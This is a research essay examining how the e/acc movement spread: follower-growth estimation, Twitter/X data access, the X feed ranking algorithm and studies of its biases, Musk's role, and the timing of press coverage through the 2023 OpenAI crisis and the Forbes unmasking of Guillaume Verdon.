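To estimate how much an endorsement did for e/acc, a researcher would need follower counts for nearly every day before and after it. Consider an invented account that gains 40 followers a day. A famous investor recommends it, and it gains 600 a day for the next week before settling at 90 a day. The excess in that week is

(600 − 40) × 7 = 3,920 followers.

The investor's endorsement may not explain all 3,920 extra followers. Suppose that a large AI company released a new model on the same day, and that similar accounts the investor had not mentioned went from 40 new followers a day to 240. Without the endorsement, the endorsed account would probably have gained about 240 a day too. On that assumption, the news explains (240 − 40) × 7 = 1,400 of the extra followers, and the endorsement explains (600 − 240) × 7 = 2,520. Economists call this method "difference in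 differences" because it subtracts the change in the comparison accounts from the change in the endorsed one.

The comparison matters even more once the excitement has passed. The account now gains 90 followers a day, up from 40. If the comparison accounts have settled at 70, only 20 of the extra 50 are due to the endorsement. Over a year, those 20 a day still add up to 7,300 followers, nearly three times as many as the endorsement brought in its first week.

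Suitable comparison accounts would be hard to find. They should resemble the endorsed account in size, subject and recent growth, but they should not belong to e/acc, because people who discovered Verdon through Andreessen might then follow bayeslord too. Comparison accounts are needed even when there is no news about AI, because events at Twitter can also change follower counts. Fortune's *Big Twitter accounts on the left are losing followers* (2022) reported that large accounts on the left lost followers and those on the right gained them after Twitter accepted Musk's offer in April 2022. Twitter's removal of fake accounts in July 2018 also changed follower counts across the site, and *Quantifying the impact of the Twitter fake accounts purge* measured the effect on 16,474 popular accounts.

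Andreessen's main endorsements both came within days of other news. His podcast recommendation in March 2023 came three days before OpenAI released GPT-4, and his "E/acc!" post came the day after Sam Altman was fired. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), a study of a rival social network, found that posts about the leading AI models come in sharp, short bursts. A jump in interest in e/acc during either week could therefore have happened without Andreessen.

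Comparison accounts cannot rule out every other explanation. If a newspaper profiles the endorsed account in the same week as the endorsement, the story brings followers to that account but not to the comparison accounts. The researcher would then need hourly follower counts, or would have to ask new followers how they found the account.

### The figures for e/acc

The only dated follower counts for a founder come from around the time Forbes named Verdon. On 1 December 2023, Baker-White reported that the Beff Jezos account had 50,000 followers. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, Verdon said that he "had just reached 50K followers" when journalists told him that his identity was of public interest. Santiago Cortés put the number at 67,100 in *E/acc rising*, an undated newsletter essay from just after the Forbes article.

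Between the announcement of e/acc on 31 May 2022 and the Forbes article, the account gained at most about 91 followers a day on average. At that rate, it would have needed another six months to gain the next 17,100. If it gained them in a week, which is only a guess, it gained more than 2,400 a day. That is close to the rate that Dilley and her colleagues found suspicious, but it has an obvious innocent explanation, since Forbes had just revealed who Beff Jezos was.

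Even this jump can't be attributed to the Forbes article alone, because Extropic announced its investors on 4 December and Verdon's supporters were protesting loudly about the article. But press exposure and the argument that followed brought the account a third more followers within a short time. There are no comparable before-and-after follower counts for Andreessen's recommendation in March, the tags in July or the manifesto in October.

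An average of 91 new followers a day also doesn't show when they arrived. If Beff Jezos had 30,000 followers by the end of February 2023, the founders had built most of the audience themselves. If he had 3,000, nearly all of it came after Andreessen began paying attention, though ChatGPT's success might explain much of the increase. The couple of hundred likes that e/acc's better-known posts drew in 2022 suggest a small audience, but likes are a poor measure of follower numbers. Verdon told Fridman that he had found it fulfilling to build a large following from zero without relying on his identity or achievements. That fairly describes how he began, but after March 2023 he could draw on other people's reputations.

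The number of accounts that carried the tag is even less certain. Santiago Cortés observed that regular users with "e/acc" in their names or biographies outnumbered the well-connected ones, but gave no number. She also noted at least seven variants of the label, so a count would depend on which variants the researcher included and whether they read the profiles closely enough to exclude jokes.

The largest figure in circulation comes from Finlay McPherson, who wrote in The Spark's *Effective Accelerationism* that e/acc's believers had "hundreds of thousands of followers" across several platforms. It is also the least useful, because he gave no source and adding up followers counts someone who follows ten e/acc accounts ten times. Andreessen's account alone could make up most of such a total, and many people may follow a famous investor without sharing his views.

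The size of Andreessen's and Tan's audiences would not measure how many people they brought to e/acc, because an endorsement can introduce the movement's founders only to people who do not already follow them. If half of Tan's most active readers were already following Beff Jezos in the summer of 2023, that half learned little from Tan's tag.

No one has published evidence that fake or coordinated accounts promoted e/acc, or a test for such accounts. The two main founders, Verdon and bayeslord, were at least different people. Verdon told Fridman that he was not bayeslord, and both had spoken in the same Twitter Space with Andreessen. When Fridman asked whether armies of bots worried him, Verdon replied that language models should have freedom of speech too. This opinion is unusual but does not suggest that he used bots.

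Studies of related subjects do not fill the gap. *Visualizing the Evolution of Twitter (X.com) Conversations* (2024) analysed the debate on X about the letter calling for a pause in AI training, in which e/acc's supporters had a strong interest, but it focused on how the letter changed discussion of ChatGPT. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* includes a follow graph of 349 pro-AI activists, but they are on a different network and may have no connection with e/acc.

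A study that could decide between the rival accounts of e/acc would need:

- daily follower counts for Beff Jezos and bayeslord from May 2022 to the end of 2023, with the same figures for similar accounts outside the movement
- a monthly count of profiles containing the tag
- the follows among those accounts, with dates
- the overlap between the founders' followers and those of Andreessen and Tan before each endorsement
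- the posts and reposts of tagged accounts, with exact times

### Access to the data

Before 2023, a university team could have collected much of this through Twitter's application programming interface (API), which lets outside software request data in bulk. Twitter then restricted access and raised its prices. *Social bots weaken activist cohesion* (2026) cites a Verge article from 31 May 2023, which reported that the new policy was "already chilling academic research". That summer, as the data became scarce, Andreessen and Tan adopted the tag and made investors' support conspicuous.

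Archived web pages offer a partial substitute. *Evolution of Retweet Rates in Twitter User Careers*, a 2021 dataset, includes follower counts taken from old copies of Twitter profiles in the Internet Archive. Anyone could try the same for the founders of e/acc, although the copies may be too far apart to show how a count changed in a single week. The volunteer group Archive Team notes that X requires visitors to log in to see a user's feed, so new copies are also harder to make.

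Community Archive, a volunteer project, asks people to download their Twitter data and upload it to a shared collection, partly because, it says, the company charges "exorbitantly" for access. The collection held about a million tweets when Shehata described it in *Twitter shut off API access*, and 6.9 million when anantham used it in *map-tpot* to map follows and centrality in a circle of users known as "this part of Twitter". A similar map of e/acc would include only people who chose to take part, which would probably exclude Zestular, who had stopped posting by March 2023.

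Other collections are large but too coarse to show what any particular group was doing. *THIS Was Twitter, and Now You Can Study it Too* (2025) presents ten years of Twitter history as daily totals for each country.

The most promising source is a sample of 9.4 billion tweets that the Internet Archive saved between 2011 and early 2023. Tweets collected this way normally include the author's profile at the time, with the biography and follower count. A researcher could search the sample for "e/acc", estimate how many active accounts used the tag in each month of 2022, and see how quickly the founders' audiences were growing. That would test whether a community existed before any prominent investor is known to have joined it.

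The sample cannot show what the investors added. It ends in early 2023, when Twitter shut down the stream that supplied it, according to Archivarix's *Twitter Stream Grab*. Andreessen's first known appearance with the founders was in March of that year. X may still hold the dated follows and reposts from later months, but outsiders can study them only with the company's permission.

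## What Elon Musk and X's ranking added

Elon Musk could have made e/acc better known by talking about it, by changing Twitter after he bought it in October 2022, or through a ranking system that gave more reach to accounts he engaged with. Research on the platform makes the ranking effect plausible for accounts in general, but no published study has tested it on e/acc. Musk also often disagreed with the movement about AI regulation.

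### Musk's replies and reposts

Replies and reposts from Musk would have helped e/acc most directly, but there is little evidence about them. Nobody appears to have published a count of his exchanges with Beff Jezos or his posts about e/acc. Unlike Andreessen and Tan, he is not known to have put "e/acc" in his profile.

Existing data could fill part of this gap. For a study of Twitter's ranking, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, 2025) obtained all of Musk's posts from the day he took over until late February 2023 and extracted every account he had replied to or retweeted. Anyone with that list could check it for the founders' names to see whether he had noticed them before Andreessen did.

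Finding them there would be weak evidence of Musk's intentions, because he replies to many people. Of the 2,667 accounts that the study analysed in detail, he had interacted with 217, or about one in twelve.

### What changed after the purchase

Before Musk bought Twitter, a blue tick meant that the company had confirmed who an account belonged to, and most ticks went to organisations and public figures. Musk sold the tick to anyone who subscribed to Twitter Blue, so an anonymous engineer could have the same mark as a newspaper columnist. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the code that Twitter published in March 2023 also multiplied subscribers' ranking scores by between two and four.

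A higher score does not guarantee a larger audience, because a post that few people want to read can score badly even after its score is multiplied. Efstratiou and colleagues studied feeds from February 2023 and found that, after controlling for other differences, Blue subscribers gained no more visibility from the algorithm than unverified accounts did. Official business and government accounts lost visibility. If the same was true of e/acc's pseudonymous posters, they gained visibility relative to newspapers and officials whether or not they paid for Blue.

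In July 2023 X also began sharing advertising revenue with subscribers whose posts drew enough views. This is the only way Musk's company might have paid e/acc members, though nobody has published what any of them earned. The program hardly amounts to sponsorship, since it began fourteen months after the movement got its name. The payments also rewarded attention, which gave everyone on the platform a reason to pick fights, and an AI safety advocate with the same audience could have earned them too.

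The platform's users may also have changed. After Twitter accepted Musk's offer in April 2022, Michelle Obama lost more than 10,000 followers overnight and the Republican congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene gained 41,181, according to Fortune. But Joe Biden gained 26,000, and it was unclear whether people were leaving or Twitter was deleting bots. An influx of Musk's admirers would have given e/acc a friendlier audience, though the follower counts of political figures don't show what new users thought of AI.

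Beff Jezos announced e/acc five weeks after Twitter agreed to be sold to Musk and five months before Musk owned it. Musk could not yet have changed the site's rules or ranking, but his offer was already affecting who used it.

### How the "For You" feed picks posts

X offers a "Following" feed, limited to accounts the user follows, and a default "For You" feed, which adds posts from other accounts and ranks everything. Of the participants in a 2023 experiment described below, 76% were already using "For You" when they joined.

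Twitter first published some of its ranking code on 31 March 2023. According to Fortune (2023), a program called Home Mixer gathered possible tweets from several sources, and a machine-learning model then assessed them. CSMaP, New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, examined a file that seemed to give the values used in ranking. Taken at face value, those values made a like worth half a retweet, a reply worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the original poster answered worth 75 retweets.

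Those values would have suited the founders of e/acc, who argued with friends and opponents at all hours and tried to write posts catchy enough for the algorithm. But AI safety advocates who answered their critics would also have benefited, and arguments between the two camps could have made both more visible.

The current system works differently. xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the documentation for a version released in May 2026, describes these steps:

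1. The system looks up which accounts the user follows and which posts the user has recently liked, answered or shared.
2. It collects recent posts from followed accounts. It also searches everyone else's posts by turning the user's history and each post into lists of numbers and selecting the posts whose numbers match the user's best.
3. It removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from blocked or muted accounts.
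4. A model based on Grok, xAI's language model, predicts how likely this user is to like, answer, repost, hide or report each remaining post.
5. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results.
6. It adjusts the scores of posts from strangers and lowers those of repeated posts by one author.
7. It selects the posts with the highest scores and makes a final check for spam, violence and deleted posts.

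The formula in the fifth step is

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

X published working weights for its ranking on 13 August 2026. *X published the real rules of reach* (Foreground Digital, 2026) lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −43.2 for marking a post "not interested". *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) likewise reports that copying a link counts forty times as much as a like. The weights partly make up for how rare an action is, and X changes them from time to time.

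Suppose the system is comparing two posts for the same reader. An agreeable post about technology has a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of "not interested". A taunt about decels has chances of 4%, 5% and 0.3%. Ignoring all other actions, their scores are

agreeable post: 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 5 − 0.001 × 43.2 ≈ 0.057

taunt: 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 5 − 0.003 × 43.2 ≈ 0.140

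The taunt scores about two and a half times as high, and the formula treats expected replies the same whether they are friendly or furious. But provocation helps a post only if few readers are annoyed enough to hide it. If the chance of "not interested" doubled to 0.6%, the taunt's score would drop to about 0.011, below the agreeable post's.

According to Foreground Digital, X's ranking counts a predicted reply four times as much if the reader and the author follow each other. That would favour a close circle of friends like the one that started e/acc. But hardly anyone was using the label by 2026, so the present weights cannot explain how it spread in 2023.

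The published code is also limited as evidence about Musk. The 2023 version contained labels that identified Democrats, Republicans and Musk's tweets. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the researcher Gregor Wiedemann says that earlier versions directly revealed a preference for Musk's posts. But Efstratiou and colleagues think the labels were probably there for testing and monitoring. A label used only for monitoring would not change how Musk's posts were ranked, so its presence is weak evidence of a boost.

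According to the 2026 documentation, X has removed every hand-written feature from the system and relies on the Grok-based model to learn what users want. Favouritism is now harder to find by reading the code, because it could be in the model's millions of learned values. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that the version released in January 2026 was "redacted" and did not allow a real audit (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*).

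Pensler reported in *Auf GitHub* that the August release included more code and a tool that lets regular posters see how the ranking system has treated them. The release came about three years too late to help the founders find out what had happened to their posts when e/acc was growing.

### Accounts that Musk engaged with

The best evidence that attention from Musk was associated with greater reach comes from February 2023, shortly before Andreessen joined the founders in a Twitter Space. Another research team had simultaneously recorded the "For You" and chronological feeds of 806 Americans, so it was possible to compare the accounts each person saw with the algorithm to those they would have seen without it. Efstratiou and colleagues reanalysed these feeds, mostly using a group of 188 left-leaning and 188 right-leaning people.

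Musk gained more than anyone. His posts appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of the 376 people (25%) and in the algorithmic feeds of 179 (48%). President Biden's official account, the next most visible, appeared in 74 chronological feeds and 68 algorithmic ones.

The algorithm also gave wider reach to accounts that Musk had replied to or retweeted, showing each to about 1.5 more of the 376 participants than otherwise similar accounts. Most accounts in the study reached only a few participants. The effect was large by the usual statistical standard (a Cohen's d of 0.93) and was the strongest positive association in the analysis.

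Musk's attention may not have caused the gain. He might have replied to accounts that were already becoming popular, or that resembled one another in ways the researchers did not measure. The accounts he engaged with also posted more "agitating" material than others, and such posts gained reach on their own. The researchers adjusted for this, but they used a language model to label the posts and checked its labels on only 200 posts, which one of them had read. All the factors together explained about a quarter of the variation in which accounts gained or lost.

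The result is even harder to apply to e/acc. The analysis included only accounts that at least three of the 376 participants followed, and in February 2023 Beff Jezos may well have been too obscure to be included. Even if an account of his size would have gained as much as the larger ones, it would have done so only if Musk replied to it.

The study suggests another explanation for e/acc's reach. Accounts gained reach by stirring up conflict and lost it by posting political material or links to other sites. The founders made fun of effective altruists and often explained their views in the tweets themselves. If that style helped them, it could have done so without Musk's attention.

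### Experiments on political content

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment, which took place in the summer of 2023, while Andreessen and Tan were adopting the tag. The researchers randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks; 4,965 people finished. Switching to the algorithm made people who had previously used the chronological feed 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were used to it.

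Whom people followed seems to explain this. Among users who started on the chronological feed, 8.0% of those who stayed on it followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed. The comparison involved fewer than 600 people, so the true difference could be anywhere from half a percentage point to seven points. According to a summary by the University of St.Gallen, people kept following the accounts they had found even after the algorithm was turned off.

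E/acc could have benefited in the same way. If the feed showed a programmer one of Verdon's jokes in July 2023 and she followed him, he would have kept her as a reader even if the ranking later changed. But Gauthier and colleagues measured conservative and activist accounts, and e/acc does not clearly belong among them, since its supporters split about evenly between left and right in one informal poll.

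Later audits found a similar political tilt. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) found that political posts made up 38.0% of the "Following" feed and were 14.2% more common in "For You", or about 43% of that feed. Right-leaning posts gained among users of every political type, so conservatives' preferences alone don't explain the tilt. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) tracked posts by 436 German politicians and found that the default feed showed more from the far-right AfD than from any other party. X may not have favored the party deliberately, because AfD politicians may also have attracted more likes and retweets.

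Musk's ownership cannot be the whole cause of the tilt. Before he bought Twitter, its researchers and outside academics studied about two million users and found that the algorithm favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources.

In a 2024 working paper, Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic reported that engagement with Musk's posts jumped in mid-July 2024, at about the time he endorsed Trump, with views more than doubling. One history of e/acc places the movement's peak that summer. But Graham and Andrejevic compared Musk with political accounts during an election campaign, and a larger audience for Musk would have helped e/acc only when he mentioned it.

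None of these studies counted posts about e/acc or compared how often its supporters appeared in the two feeds. They show that X's ranking raised some kinds of accounts above others, so it could have boosted e/acc. A researcher would need 2023 feeds from people interested in AI to detect such a boost, because a few hundred ordinary Americans would probably have seen almost no e/acc posts in either feed.

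### Musk's record and the founders' hopes

There is no record of Musk giving e/acc money, staff or organisation. He also opposed e/acc's side in two major AI policy disputes. In March 2023 he signed the letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In August 2024 he posted that it was a tough decision but California should probably pass SB 1047, a bill requiring safety precautions from developers of the largest models. Andreessen's firm campaigned against the bill, and the governor vetoed it.

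Musk's motives for signing the letter may have been mixed. Less than four months later he was promoting his new AI company, xAI, which he said was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI (McBride and Metz, 2023, *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*). A pause would have held back the rivals he was trying to catch. Self-interest is a weaker explanation for his support of SB 1047, which would presumably have applied to xAI too. Whatever his motives, someone secretly promoting e/acc would have had little reason to sign its opponents' best-known proposal.

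The founders had expected something different from Musk. In the March 2023 conversation that diyhpl.us transcribed, Verdon said that Musk wanted to take civilisation to other planets but "can't just produce the tech. He has to fix the culture." Verdon thought Musk had bought Twitter for this reason. He argued that if doomers controlled search engines, social media and chatbots, they would control what everyone thought, and humanity would never reach the stars.

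Andreessen, who knew Musk, was more cautious in the same conversation. When Masad said he hoped Musk would build an open AI model, Andreessen replied that Musk was "clearly activated on this topic" and generally meant what he said, but that he did not know what Musk would do. Musk signed the letter before the end of the month.

Verdon continued to admire Musk. In December 2023, Mollman reported, he defended billionaires as "kind of proof-of-stake voting", a reference to a system in some cryptocurrencies that gives more say to people who hold more coins. He preferred them to politicians, who he thought won office by speaking well on television. This is an odd position for someone who described e/acc as a revolt against control from above, since Musk now owned the platform where e/acc had grown up and could change its rules whenever he liked.

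## When the press noticed, and why

Business Insider is the first large outlet known to have covered e/acc. It published its article on 28 July 2023, about fourteen months after the founders named the movement, and the headline referred to an "obscure theory" that Marc Andreessen had embraced. Coverage then came in bursts after Andreessen's manifesto in October, Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI in November and the unmasking of Guillaume Verdon in December.

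This order suggests that reporters noticed e/acc because of its famous admirers. But AI was becoming a much bigger story in the same months, and the fight at OpenAI had reporters looking for people to speak for each side of the argument over how fast to develop it.

### The chronology

A few people in the media knew of e/acc before July 2023. Know Your Meme was recording the popularity of e/acc jokes by about April, and the founders appeared on a podcast in March. Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, first heard of e/acc around the end of 2022 and dismissed it as "a fringe novelty". Nobody has published a systematic count of the coverage, so an earlier article may exist.

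Jones (2023), in *Marc Andreessen just dropped a ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’*, covered Andreessen's manifesto for Fortune on the afternoon it came out. The next day another Fortune article (2023) called it "effective-accelerationist". Within three months, the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, the Spanish newspaper El País, the American online publication The Free Press and Mike Solana's technology publication Pirate Wires (2023) had all written about e/acc.

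| Date | Outlet | Days since e/acc was named | Apparent prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July 2023 | Business Insider | 423 | "e/acc" in Andreessen's and Garry Tan's profiles |
| 7 September | The Irish Times | 464 | The same two profiles |
| 7 October | The Information | 494 | The movement's spread in Silicon Valley; the opening scene includes Tan |
| 16–17 October | Fortune | 503–504 | Andreessen's manifesto |
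| 10 November | Süddeutsche Zeitung | 528 | Probably the manifesto |
| 19 November | Fortune (Lichtenberg) | 537 | Altman's dismissal and Andreessen's posts about it |
| 1 December | Forbes | 549 | Its own discovery of who Beff Jezos was |
| 2 December | Pirate Wires | 550 | The Forbes article |
| 10 December | The New York Times (Roose) | 558 | A party in November, then the Forbes article |
| 19 December | The Free Press | 567 | The OpenAI crisis |
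| 29 December | Lex Fridman's podcast | 577 | An interview with the newly named Verdon |
| 6 January 2024 | El País | 585 | No single event; the headline quotes the slogan "Accelerate or die" |

Three of these entries fall in the 80 days between the Business Insider article and the manifesto, and nine fall in the 82 days from the manifesto to the El País article. The table is a selection, and e/acc was still a minor subject at the end of the period it covers. Émile Torres wrote in Truthdig on 14 December that, with a few exceptions, the popular media had published very little about the movement.

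Andreessen talked with the founders in a Twitter Space in early March 2023 and recommended a podcast about them on March 11, 139 days before the Business Insider article. No large outlet is known to have reported either event. A tag in a famous man's profile was much easier for reporters to notice than a long conversation on Twitter, and they could describe the tag in a sentence.

### What makes a story

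Media researchers have long argued that well-known people make an event more newsworthy. In 1965 Johan Galtung and Mari Ruge studied Norwegian newspapers' coverage of crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus, and proposed a list of features that help an event become news, including the involvement of elite people. Tony Harcup and Deirdre O'Neill checked the list against British newspapers in 2001 and drew up their own, with separate entries for the "power elite" and for celebrities. Their 2017 revision added conflict and exclusivity.

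E/acc had almost none of these features in May 2022. Its founders used pseudonyms, and nothing had happened except that they had published a newsletter. By the end of 2023, reporters could write about a billionaire, a pop star who had played at an e/acc party, a boardroom fight and a secret identity. But researchers draw up such lists from published stories and rarely see the ones editors turned down, so they can't easily tell which feature got a story published.

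Roose described changing his mind about the movement. He treated it as beginning to matter when it gained the support of Andreessen and Tan, and of Altman, who jokingly replied "you cannot out-accelerate me" to one of Beff Jezos's tweets. But he published his column after the OpenAI crisis, and nine days after Forbes named Verdon, rather than when Andreessen joined the Space, adopted the tag or wrote the manifesto.

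The press also responded differently to similar ideas depending on who wrote them, which suggests that fame mattered. No large outlet is known to have covered the founders' notes of July 2022 in the year after they appeared. In June 2023, Andreessen published an essay attacking people who feared AI, and Fortune covered it about a day later in Gordon (2023), *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen*. The comparison is imperfect because ChatGPT had come out in the meantime and made many more readers curious about AI. Andreessen's essays were also easier to follow than the founders' argument from thermodynamics.

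Journalists often connected Andreessen with e/acc more explicitly than he did. His manifesto never used the name, but Vice wrote that it invoked "an obscure online ideology" called effective accelerationism, and the Financial Times and Süddeutsche Zeitung made the same connection. This coverage of the manifesto gave e/acc much of its October publicity.

From the beginning, the press presented e/acc as a story about rich people. The column in The Irish Times opens with the tech elite's taste for extremes such as 20-hour fasts and bunkers. Mother Jones (2024) ran its feature in an issue about American oligarchy. Mollman wrote about an interview with Verdon, but the headline began with Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk. Most readers probably heard of Andreessen's enthusiasm for e/acc before they heard of the engineers who started it, so they could easily have assumed the idea was his.

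### The fight at OpenAI

OpenAI's board fired Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, and he was chief executive again by the following Tuesday. The board gave the public little explanation, and e/acc's supporters quickly offered one. According to Dodds, a young AI entrepreneur named Christian Lewis called the dismissal "the doomer terrorist opening salvo" eight hours after it happened. Beff Jezos wrote that effective altruists had always planned to "Infiltrate. Subvert. Co-opt."

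In his Fortune article that Sunday, Lichtenberg used that post and several of Andreessen's, and presented the crisis as a struggle between "accelerationists" and "doomers". He acknowledged that nobody outside the company knew exactly why the board had acted, but said multiple reports pointed to worries about AI's dangers. He took his explanation of e/acc from Business Insider, whose July article had become a source for other journalists. A month later The Free Press described the crisis as "an ideological contest between two competing visions of the future", with effective altruists on one side and e/acc on the other.

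This coverage introduced many people to the movement. Molly White wrote in Citation Needed that the phrase "effective accelerationism" began to enter the mainstream when Altman was removed and then returned. Torres thought his return had given accelerationists a burst of momentum.

Later evidence suggests the two-sided account was mostly wrong about the cause. A person familiar with the board's thinking told Dodds that the directors were worried about Altman gathering power and escaping their supervision. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for the company, found a "breakdown in trust" between Altman and the board. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the board's decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances.

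Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reported that former directors claimed safety concerns had made the dismissal necessary, and that their successors cited the WilmerHale review in reply. OpenAI had an obvious interest in that account, but Dodds's source also played down existential risk. In any case, a director could have worried that an unsupervised chief executive was unsafe without wanting to slow AI down.

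E/acc had no known part in the directors' decision. Some directors had ties to effective altruism, but none of these accounts identifies an e/acc supporter on the board. Altman was also an odd representative of the movement, since he had spent much of the year warning politicians that AI might be an "existential" danger. The press brought e/acc into the story because the movement was the loudest declared opponent of effective altruism and its name made the opposition obvious.

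Reporters may have a habit of looking for such an enemy. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff found in 2004 that just over half of the articles they sampled on global warming in leading American newspapers gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were causing it and the view that natural changes could explain it. Scientists overwhelmingly held the first view. The question at OpenAI was less settled, but a journalist who looks for someone to answer each side can make two groups look evenly matched when one is far smaller. Axios described a divided Silicon Valley even before the crisis, reporting the day after the manifesto that venture capital firms were "taking sides" on the speed and oversight of AI.

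### The unmasking of Beff Jezos

On Friday 1 December, Emily Baker-White revealed in Forbes that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon. She had matched recordings of his voice, and forensic specialists at the University of Colorado Denver supported the match. Verdon confirmed his identity to her in an interview. He called himself "just a gentle Canadian", according to Studio Dirt, a culture newsletter, and said his persona was so intense because intensity was "what gets algorithmically amplified".

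Forbes said it had named Verdon in the public interest. In a furious reply published by Pirate Wires the next day, Solana objected that Verdon had "so little influence or power", with an early-stage start-up and 50,000 followers on an anonymous account. He said that Verdon had given the interview under extreme emotional duress, and that Baker-White had presented him as a powerful man who controlled Tan and Andreessen because they were her real targets. Solana also asked whether anyone in technology should speak to Forbes again.

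People who thought e/acc was dangerous also condemned the article. Mowshowitz told Forbes not to reveal people's names even if they advocated policies that might kill everyone, and said he had seen nobody defend the decision to name Jezos. He reported that the strongest criticism of that decision came from the blogger Scott Alexander, who had once feared that The New York Times would publish his own full name. But Mowshowitz disagreed with Solana about the rest of the article. Baker-White had written that Beff Jezos wanted growth at the expense of nearly anything else, and Mowshowitz considered this a fair summary of Jezos's views.

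Solana's account of the motive is speculation, but he was probably right that Tan and Andreessen helped make Verdon a subject for Forbes. Many pseudonymous accounts have 50,000 followers without a national magazine commissioning an analysis of their owners' voices, and Baker-White's headline called e/acc the "tech elite's" movement. Verdon's undisclosed interest in an AI hardware company was also a reason to name him, regardless of who admired him.

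Verdon quickly used the attention. He admitted who he was, declared victory and began promoting Extropic. Mowshowitz, no friend of his, thought this was the right strategy. Verdon declined to speak to Roose because he had had enough exposure for one week, but by the end of the month he was appearing on podcasts under his own name. On 29 December, Lex Fridman introduced him as the creator of the effective accelerationism movement, although zestular seems to have written its first text.

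Politicians had begun to notice too. In early December the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned a defence conference against what she called "effective acceleration", saying that people could not break things when dealing with AI. Mowshowitz thought this might be the first time a high official had mentioned the movement. E/acc had reached Business Insider about four months earlier, fourteen months after it began.

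### What the timing can show

Fame explains the July article better than it explains the amount of coverage at the end of the year. AI had been a major subject since ChatGPT's release. The New Atlantis links the growing interest in e/acc to technologists' alarm about AI, expressed in the open letter of March 2023 and in a statement that May about the "risk of extinction". Leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the statement. These warnings may have prepared an audience for e/acc, which makes little sense to someone who has never heard that AI might kill everybody.

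The warnings also gave reporters a reason to look for someone who disagreed. The Columbia Journalism Review turned to Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, for criticism in articles on both the letter and the May statement. In the second, she accused the industry of inventing a monster to distract people from its treatment of data, energy and social bias. Bender is not an accelerationist. The founders of e/acc had been attacking fears of AI for a year by then, but they don't appear to have been the obvious choice for reporters seeking a critic.

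Those two articles are a small sample, but they count against the idea that a demand for opponents was enough to bring e/acc into the news. AI coverage had been booming for eight months before the Business Insider article. Andreessen had also shown an interest in e/acc for more than four months without any large outlet reporting it. Most plausibly, reporters started writing about e/acc because of the tags in July and continued because of the crisis in November.

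The movement's own activity also drew coverage. On 20 December Xenogothic, who regarded e/acc as rebranded market optimism, described the recent articles and video essays as a response to "a flurry of activity amongst the e/acc set". Supporters had held a large party in November and posted constantly through the OpenAI crisis. Andreessen's fame cannot fully explain this activity, though he and Verdon's company both helped publicise the movement.

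Nobody seems to have compared e/acc with other online groups that had opinions about AI in 2023 but no billionaire admirers, a comparison that could separate these causes. If newspapers ignored nearly all of those groups, even during the OpenAI crisis, famous names were probably essential to e/acc's coverage. If several received similar coverage, the boom in AI news would be the better explanation.

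Even a clear result would be weak evidence of who built the movement. Reporters tend to overlook pseudonymous people talking to one another, whether those people are volunteers or employees of a hidden sponsor. A real subculture could therefore have grown for a year without a single article, then seemed to appear suddenly when a celebrity joined it. Late newspaper coverage is compatible with all four rival answers about e/acc.

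E/acc went fourteen months without an article in a large outlet, which is slightly harder to explain if it was a front for investors. A sponsor who wanted e/acc to look like a popular movement would have wanted journalists to find it, and could have hired publicists to suggest the story. Andreessen could get an essay into Fortune within a day. The delay suggests that nobody with good press contacts was trying very hard, although a patient sponsor might have preferred to let the audience grow first.

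### Grace's argument that e/acc barely exists

Katja Grace, an AI safety researcher, made the strongest case for the media's importance in a 2026 post on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet. Someone planning a documentary had interviewed people in AI safety and was discussing with her whom to interview for the e/acc side. She wondered whether there was much of an e/acc side, since she could think of very few notable members besides Beff Jezos, and the three or so supporters she had spoken to each had their own unusual views.

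Grace also found the doctrine inconsistent. At different times, she wrote, e/acc seemed to hold that AI would be immensely powerful and ought to replace humanity, or that AI would be so ordinary and slow that it was safe. Many of the arguments that she had heard from its supporters, such as that AI could cure diseases and that technology had usually been good, were ones that people in AI safety accepted. She suspected that e/acc "barely exists" and named three groups who make it seem more substantial:

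- People who find e/acc upsetting keep it in mind as an enemy, which gives it cultural importance.
- Journalists are always looking for an opponent of AI safety so that they can present more than one perspective.
- Trolls adopt the label because it makes them look like villains.

In her view, the real opposition might be someone at OpenAI who has heard a little about AI risk, finds the subject annoying and has never thought it through. That person would be dull to interview. Beff Jezos is much more useful to a journalist who wants a clear disagreement, because he has a memorable name, a theory of the universe and a willingness to argue.

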